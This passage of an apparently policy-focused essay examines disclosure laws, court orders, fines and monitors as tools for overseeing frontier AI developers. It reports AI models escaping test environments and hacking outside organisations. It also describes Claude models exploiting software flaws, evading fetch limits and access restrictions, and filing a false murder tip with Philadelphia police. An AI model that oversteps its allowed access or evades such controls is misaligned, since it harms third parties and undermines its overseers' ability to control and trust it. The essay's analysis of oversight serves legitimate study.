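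Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found better evidence by studying drinking water suppliers. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year what is in the water and whether it broke any safety standard. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must send the report to each customer, while smaller ones may use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) tracked 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and compared how violations changed at the larger and smaller ones. Having to mail the reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

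Violations are a better measure than estimated releases because they come from laboratory tests, although suppliers take many of the samples themselves. The response is still surprising, since hardly anyone can switch to another water company. To avoid angry calls and questions from local politicians, managers probably wanted to fix the problem before the next report went out.

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of roughly $40,000. Employers fined just above the cutoff are much like those fined just below it, so any difference in what followed was probably due to the press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, reports that after a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed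 73 per cent fewer violations than they would have without one, and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson thinks that employers mainly feared the reaction of their own workers.

Like OSHA's neighbouring workplaces, the leading AI developers watch each other closely and compete for the same staff, many of whom care about safety. Publishing a failure at one developer might well make the others more careful. But OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, whereas AI developers will usually report on themselves, as the factories did.

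### The case against disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. The patients, borrowers and shoppers they describe face hundreds of disclosures a year, understand few of them, and would rather not study the subject at all. Simplifying one form doesn't help much when there are so many others. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government almost nothing and offends hardly anyone. Disclosure can also do harm if it replaces a rule that would have worked, or gives the company an excuse when something goes wrong.

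There is good evidence that people don't read disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

Disclosure can even make the discloser behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated the value, and those who had to reveal how they were paid exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

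Defenders of mandated disclosure usually reply that it can work even if ordinary people don't read it. Few residents studied the Toxics Release Inventory, but journalists used it to list the worst polluters, and investors sold shares. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that experts sometimes use information well, but doubt that experts reach most of the people the disclosures are supposed to help, or that experts need the disclosures in the form lawmakers prescribe.

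This disagreement matters less for AI safety than for mortgages. Nobody expects ChatGPT users to read OpenAI's safety framework, and reading it wouldn't protect them from a pandemic that somebody else caused. The readers who matter are outside researchers, insurers, rival developers, attorneys general and judges. An insurer could use a history of escapes to set a premium. A claimant in a negligence case could show that a developer had skipped a test it had publicly called essential. These readers can handle long technical documents, so a disclosure law for frontier developers should probably require more detail than a consumer law. Such a law would still achieve nothing if the readers who understand the danger have no power over the company.

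### Tobacco: opening the files

Courts have ordered disclosure as a remedy, most thoroughly against the tobacco industry. In 1994 Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the big cigarette companies and used discovery to obtain about 35 million pages of internal documents. The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep the documents open to the public for ten years at depositories in Minneapolis and near Guildford, England. That November they settled with 46 other states and agreed to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, later built a searchable archive that now holds more than 14 million documents.

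The files showed what the companies had known about cancer and addiction while publicly denying it. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 paper that "doubt is our product". Historians, health researchers, regulators and smokers' lawyers have used the archive ever since. The lawyers no longer have to fight for the same documents in every case.

The federal government relied on many of these documents when it sued the companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. It sought $280 billion of their past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only orders that would prevent future violations. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for half a century. Because she could not make them give up the profits, she issued other orders, including one to publish corrective statements on five subjects, among them addiction,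 second-hand smoke and the false promise of "light" cigarettes.

The statements first ran in November 2017, after the companies had spent 11 years disputing the order and then its wording. In 2015, the appeals court struck out a line saying that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public", because it described past conduct and didn't prevent future fraud. The final versions began with a notice that a federal court had ordered the companies to make the statement. They appeared in newspapers and on network television, then on cigarette packs and company websites, and from 2023 in shops.

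By then the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 21 per cent to 14 per cent without the statements. In a national survey that Onyema Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues analysed in 2019, about 41 per cent of adults, and half of current smokers, had seen the statements. That is a wide reach for a court order, but exposure alone doesn't show whether anyone quit smoking.

The archives have been the more useful remedy and were harder to weaken. The companies could argue for years about each word of a new statement, but the old memos already existed. A state that settled with an AI developer could similarly insist on publishing the developer's internal test results and warnings from its employees. Some files would have to stay secret, since they might contain users' private conversations or instructions for making a weapon. An independent reviewer, rather than the company, could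 decide what to remove.

Mandated disclosure also gives other companies a reason to write less down, and a court can order the release only of what someone has recorded. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had destroyed documents and used lawyers to shield research from discovery. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will do the same with research into the dangers of their own models.

### What AI developers must report

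California was the first state to require safety disclosures from frontier developers. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety frameworks and issue a report with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law prohibits false statements about these risks.

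*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach. A legislature may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, but it may act too late if it waits. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use to check their claims and write better laws. Several of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives reports under SB 53, so they know the subject well but are no longer fully independent.

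SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

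A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face did neither. California said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI announced its part in it anyway.

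Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, for example because a model had acted on its own in ways no user had requested. An escape from a test environment would probably have qualified. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but a governor's order can't change the definitions in a statute.

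New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, but the act has a shorter deadline and gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally approved maximums ten times as high, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

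The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

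| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Much the same as in California | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after identifying the incident | Between 2 and 15 days under the code of practice |
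| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code comes closest to covering the break-in at Hugging Face, since its five-day category includes cyberattacks by the model itself. But a developer could argue that it had no duty to report the break-in, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers escapes during testing, developers don't have to report escapes at one of the times when they are most likely.

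The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and that officials would discover a concealed incident one time in five. The expected fine for hiding it would be $200,000 in California and up to $120 million in Europe, where a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. A developer might still report in California because it fears how a jury would view concealment, but that incentive comes from tort law, not SB 53.

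As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have penalised a developer under any of these laws. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by ignoring its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The dispute suggests a weakness in letting companies write the promises that officials enforce, because a company can claim to know best what its own words meant.

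The public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported in California, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must start issuing anonymized annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the summaries will have to be rather vague to hide which company did what. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can still pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

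Officials may also hear about incidents from someone other than the developer. SB 53 lets members of the public report them, so a company could report an intruder in its systems if it could tell that the intruder was a frontier model. The developer's employees are more likely to know about an incident, but late amendments narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not an ordinary engineer who comes across something alarming.

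Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, 2026). The signatories of the White House accord have only promised to hire outside auditors.

### What a company has not noticed

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. Some had exploited a software flaw to run commands on outside servers, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Others had submitted sensitive forms, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that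 the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

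An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to the police website's spam folder, so no detective wasted time on it. The police already had the tip in their records, but nothing in it showed that a machine had written it.

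Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. A false tip that nobody read falls far below the reporting threshold of any of the laws above. But if it had been a reportable incident in California, Anthropic would have reported it before the 13 October deadline. Under New York's rule, Anthropic would have been about six days late. Even a law requiring a report within an hour of discovery could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

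Anthropic was working on the problem during those 72 days. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' hacking tests and found three break-ins at outside organisations, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the gap in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic therefore learned of this break-in about seven months after it happened, and only because it was preparing records for an outside organisation.

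Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 working years, so some automation is unavoidable. But a model may overlook the same kinds of mistake that it makes. The wider search found no other case as serious as the four break-ins, which may well be right. Anthropic announced that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip, which it considers much less serious than the break-ins.

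Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies in May, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A reporting deadline would help in a case like Google's if the company knew about the incident and the law covered it, but it would not help with incidents a company hasn't found.

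A deadline that starts at discovery can discourage developers from searching their transcripts, because a developer that discovers nothing cannot miss the deadline. American health privacy rules address this by treating a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known of it with reasonable diligence. An AI law could do the same and define reasonable diligence, for example by requiring developers to keep logs of every model with internet access and search them weekly. With weekly searches, Anthropic might have found the tip by late July, if the search could recognise it.

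Developers also need a reason to search thoroughly when the results may end up in court. Florida has built much of its case against OpenAI on incidents that OpenAI reported. Aviation has had a partial solution since 1976, when American pilots were first allowed to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly waive the fine for an escape that the developer finds and reports promptly, while still letting the victims sue.

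The waiver would depend on the developer telling the truth about when it found the escape, so someone outside the company would need access to the logs. Conrad Stosz of the oversight group Transluce, who used to run the federal government's AI testing centre, said after the October report that voluntary disclosure "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". An outside reviewer who sampled the transcripts could also estimate how many incidents the company was missing. If the reviewer planted 100 fake incidents in the logs and the company's search found 60 of them, regulators would have reason to suspect it was missing about 40 per cent of similar real ones.

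## How orders are enforced, and how long it takes

After a court makes an order, the defendant usually reports on its own compliance, and someone other than the defendant or the judge has to check whether the report is true.

### From an order to contempt

A company that loses in court can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Once the order is in force, a claimant who suspects a breach files a motion to enforce the order. The judge can hear witnesses and demand internal documents, then clarify the order or hold the company in contempt.

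Civil contempt aims to make the company obey, or to compensate the claimant for losses the disobedience caused. There is no jury, but the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, which is more than an ordinary lawsuit requires. A civil penalty meant to force obedience must end when the company obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and a serious penalty requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges can jail people for either kind of contempt, but they almost never jail executives of large companies.

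Either side can ask a federal judge to change an order if the facts or the law have changed significantly. Most orders also expire. The order about Google's search engine lasts six years, and the FTC's privacy orders typically last 20. An order written in 2020 around the dangers of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, would have needed rewriting several times by 2026.

### Fines and the gain from disobedience

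Suppose a court orders a developer to take a model off the market until an outside tester has examined it. The model makes a profit of $1.2 billion a month, or $40 million a day. If the fine for disobeying is $1 million a day, the company is still $39 million a day better off keeping the model on sale. The fine would have to exceed $40 million a day for obeying to be cheaper.

In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to share technical information with competitors. From December 2005 it fined the company €1.5 million a day for not complying, when Microsoft's sales were above $100 million a day. Microsoft did not fully comply until October 2007.

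A judge who doesn't know how much a company gains by disobeying can set a fine that grows. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington ordered Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account or pay a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter was three days late and paid $350,000. On the same schedule, the daily fine for the developer in the example would pass $40 million on the eleventh day, and by the fourteenth its total fines would exceed what it had earned by disobeying.

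Such a fine starts only after the judge has found the developer in contempt. If that takes 15 months, the developer will already have made $18 billion. A judge can sometimes take those profits or order compensation, but a claimant who fears a catastrophe may have no measurable loss. A judge also can't simply announce a list of fines in advance for future breaches. A Virginia judge did this during a miners' strike and imposed more than $64 million in fines on the union. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that these fines were criminal penalties, which required a jury trial, because they punished many separate violations of a complicated order.

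A settlement avoids much of this difficulty, since a company can agree to penalties in advance, as Volkswagen did.

### Facebook's privacy order

In August 2012 the FTC completed a settlement that barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to have a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC later alleged that Facebook broke the order within four months. Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy page that apps used by a user's friends could also collect that user's data, and some of this data sharing continued until at least June 2018.

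Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy controls and report every two years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, whose report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through an app.

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty ever and equal to about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. That is about $2.5 million for each day of the five and a half years from the removal of the warning to June 2018. Facebook's shares rose when newspapers first reported the amount. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's business model alone. Nobody has shown publicly how much Facebook earned from the breach, so it is impossible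 to say whether it earned more than the penalty.

The new order lasts 20 years and gave assessors more power. They must do their own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers tell them, and the FTC can remove an assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the company is complying with the required privacy programme, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if the certificate is false.

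According to IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users*, the stronger assessor found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme of Facebook, now called Meta. In May 2023 the FTC used these findings to propose banning Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed barring Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

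Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The American Action Forum, a policy group, complained that the FTC was relying on an outdated report, the assessor's first, from 2021. The second objection is fair, but it also counts against a system in which two years pass between reports.

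Meta went to court to stop the changes. One judge denied Meta a preliminary injunction in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Another had ruled that he had no power to intervene, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In April 2026 the government was still opposing Meta's latest attempt to keep the FTC from reopening the settlement (Yuan and Swift, 2026). By then nearly three years had passed since the FTC's proposal, and about five since the assessor's report.

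### Apple and the App Store

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020. Apple takes a 30 per cent commission on most digital purchases inside iPhone apps, and it did not let developers include links to other ways of paying. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case against OpenAI, ordered Apple to allow the links. Appeals kept the order from taking effect until January 2024.

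Apple had considered two ways of complying. It could charge no commission on purchases made through a link but restrict how links looked and where they appeared, or it could lift most of those restrictions and charge 27 per cent. It adopted the restrictions from the first plan and the commission from the second. A developer that paid 4 per cent to process a payment would keep $6.90 of a $10 sale made through a link, compared with $7.00 through Apple. Anyone who tapped a link also saw a full-page warning, and Apple employees had discussed how to make it "scarier".

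In March 2024, Epic asked the court to enforce the order. After hearing Apple's witnesses in May, the judge suspected that Apple had invented the reasons it gave in court for its decision, and ordered it to produce every document about that decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents showed that Apple had calculated how much inconvenience would make the links unprofitable for developers.

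In a contempt order on 30 April 2025, which Apple (2026) later filed with the Supreme Court, Judge Gonzalez Rogers banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app, effective immediately. She also found that Apple's vice-president of finance had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to investigate him and the company. But Apple paid no fine for disobeying the injunction for 15 months, because Epic hadn't asked for one. It had to pay only for misusing legal privilege, by covering the cost of reviewing the documents and Epic's legal fees on that issue.

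Writing for the federal appeals court in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2025) upheld the finding that Apple was in contempt. Apple had argued that the order did not mention commissions. Smith answered that a high enough commission prohibits links as effectively as a ban does, and that a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order. But he reversed the permanent ban on commissions because Apple could never end it by obeying. The trial judge could instead have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one and she approved it.

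The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a party can be held in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" through conduct the injunction doesn't mention. The Court's docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) sets the argument for 11 January 2027. The federal government supports neither side but agrees with Apple on this point, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). Meanwhile, in August 2026, Apple proposed a 15 per cent commission (Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*).

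The ruling will matter for orders against AI developers, which have to be specific to be enforceable. Suppose a judge forbids any training run above a certain amount of computing power until an outsider has tested the developer's containment. The developer could split one large run into two just below the limit and combine the results. A judge who could enforce only the order's exact words would have to write a new one, and the developer could look for another gap. Smith quoted an earlier court's warning that under such a rule "injunctions would spring loopholes".

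Apple's position is stronger where an order is unclear. In 2019 the Supreme Court said contempt is improper if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order forbade the conduct. Orders about AI may often leave such doubt, because the technology changes and words like "autonomous" have no settled meaning. But Smith's approach already protects a company that acts in good faith on a reasonable reading of the order, and Apple's own documents showed that it had not done so.

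### What a monitor can see

Epic spent months in court before it got the documents that proved its case. A monitor with a right to see those documents could have found the problem much sooner.

In an earlier case against Apple, a judge found in 2013 that the company had conspired to raise the price of e-books, and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor its antitrust compliance. Defendants normally pay for their monitors, and Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour. Apple complained about a bill of more than $138,000 for his first two weeks and tried to have him removed. An appeals court let him stay but limited him to checking that Apple had a compliance programme and was training its staff, so he could not investigate whether it was breaking the law again.

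Microsoft's 2002 settlement provides a better model for technical work. Microsoft paid for a committee of three software experts, who had an office at its headquarters, a staff of engineers, and access to its employees and source code. Microsoft chose one member, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft had to supply technical documents to competitors, and the engineers found so many faults in them that the company agreed to rewrite them and the judge extended the order. But the settlement barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court.

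Research on whether monitors work comes mainly from policing. The federal government has investigated many American police departments for violating people's rights, and some cases ended in agreements overseen by a court-appointed monitor. In *Going Local* (2020), the criminologist Li Sian Goh linked those agreements to about 29 per cent fewer killings by police, but found no clear effect in cases without such a monitor. The monitored agreements may have been stricter in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole reduction. Police killings are also much easier to count than near misses at an AI company.

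A monitor of a frontier developer would need staff who could train models, break into computer networks and search millions of transcripts. Most people with these skills have worked for one of the developers or might want to, so a court would have to bar them from taking a job with a developer for some time afterwards. The court should also choose the monitor and set the fee, because auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more honestly when the factories didn't choose or pay them directly.

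The monitor would need access to the raw logs of training and testing, and to a version of the model without its usual refusals. Records of computer use would help reveal secret training, but only if they were nearly complete. For example, a developer might have 1 million chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. If the monitor could not account for a tenth of the chips, that tenth could complete about 10^26 operations in a month, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

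Such access is risky, because anyone who stole the monitor's files might get the model. To reduce that risk, the monitor's staff could work on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. Unlike Microsoft's committee, they should be able to give those findings directly to the judge.

### Years for a remedy, months for a model

The table shows the time from the day the government sued to when the remedy first took effect or, for Google, to the day the judge chose a remedy. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and three numbered successors by the following February. Many releases are small improvements, so the last column uses a rate of only one important new model every six months.

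| Case | Government sued | First result | Time taken | Important AI models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | November 1974 | January 1984: separate companies take over local lines | 9 years | 18 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002: judge approves the settlement | 4½ years | 9 |
| Tobacco statements | September 1999 | November 2017: first statements appear | 18 years | 36 |
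| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025: judge chooses remedies, now on appeal | Nearly 5 years | About 10 |
| Volkswagen | January 2016 | October 2016: judge approves the buybacks | 10 months | 1 or 2 |

Some of these figures are generous. Microsoft was still correcting its technical documents years after 2002, and the last parts of its settlement didn't expire until 2011. An order about how a developer contains and tests all its models would stay useful for longer than an order about one model, which would usually be useless after nine more had appeared.

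The Volkswagen case settled quickly partly because the company had admitted the cheating before the government sued, which left mainly the remedy to negotiate. Regulators could also refuse to approve its new diesel cars for sale, which made delay expensive. The judge set short deadlines and appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, to help the sides settle. The tobacco companies, by contrast, denied everything and appealed repeatedly. AT&T took seven years to settle and two more to divide its business.

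Agencies that can act without a judge are even faster, but the Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5 so quickly that Anthropic had no chance to contest the evidence first. A temporary restraining order is a compromise, because a judge can grant one within days and hear the full argument later. IYO obtained one against OpenAI's use of the name "io" within two weeks of suing.

OpenAI has also admitted that its models escaped during training and testing, so a case about containment should be quicker than one about whether advanced AI is too dangerous to build. But Volkswagen had broken a numerical limit on emissions, and no law yet sets a similar limit for containment, so OpenAI could still spend years arguing that it took reasonable care.

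### Defendants outside the court's reach

A fine works only if the court can collect it. Courts will often enforce a foreign judgment for an ordinary debt, but they rarely enforce a foreign injunction or penalty. Clearview AI has relied on this to resist regulators in Europe.

Courts can more easily enforce orders against a company that wants local customers. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, after it refused to suspend certain accounts and closed its office in the country. He also took about $3 million from the bank accounts of X and of Starlink, another Musk company. X gave in and paid its fines, and Brazilians could use it again within six weeks.

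An American court could do something similar to a Chinese developer that sells access to its model in the United States, for example by freezing the payments it receives there. A cloud company that knowingly kept hosting the model in breach of an injunction could also be in contempt. Neither measure would affect a developer that had published its model's weights and had no American business.

### When the risk moves to a rival

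Developers often argue that an order against one of them only sends customers, staff and investment to a less careful rival. The Dutch appeal court accepted a version of this argument when it reversed the order against Shell, reasoning that other companies could sell the fuel instead.

Suppose everyone who uses a leading model adds the same small amount to the total risk, which starts at 100 units. A court orders safeguards that halve the risk per user but make the model less convenient, so some users switch to a rival's model that is twice as risky per user as the leading model was before the order. If a fifth of all users switch, those who stay contribute 40 units and those who switch contribute another 40, for a total of 80. If half switch, the total rises to 125, which is higher than before the order. The order reduces the total risk only if fewer than a third of users switch.

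Climate policy offers some evidence about how much harm moves elsewhere. In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies of what happens when one group of countries limits its carbon emissions. Most of the estimates suggested that 5 to 25 per cent of the reduction would reappear as higher emissions in other countries. The share could be much higher for AI, because customers can switch suppliers far more easily than a steelmaker can move a factory. But much of the danger from AI doesn't depend on customers. If a court makes OpenAI contain its models properly during testing, for example, that does not by itself cause a model to escape from Google.

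American courts have been unsympathetic to defendants who say that someone else will do the harm anyway. In a 2007 Supreme Court case, the federal government argued that limiting emissions from American cars was pointless because China and India would emit more. The Court answered that a remedy can be worthwhile even if it only slows the damage.

An order can also influence companies it doesn't bind. OSHA's press releases reduced violations at neighbouring workplaces they didn't name, and a developer that sees a rival lose in court may improve its own containment before anyone sues. This is less likely when the safety measures take a long time. A developer can fix its logs and test networks without falling far behind, but one that stops training for six months may lose its lead, and its rivals would have good reason to keep training. To get a long pause, a court or legislature would have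 to bind all the leading developers at once, including those in other countries, and no single court has power over all of them.
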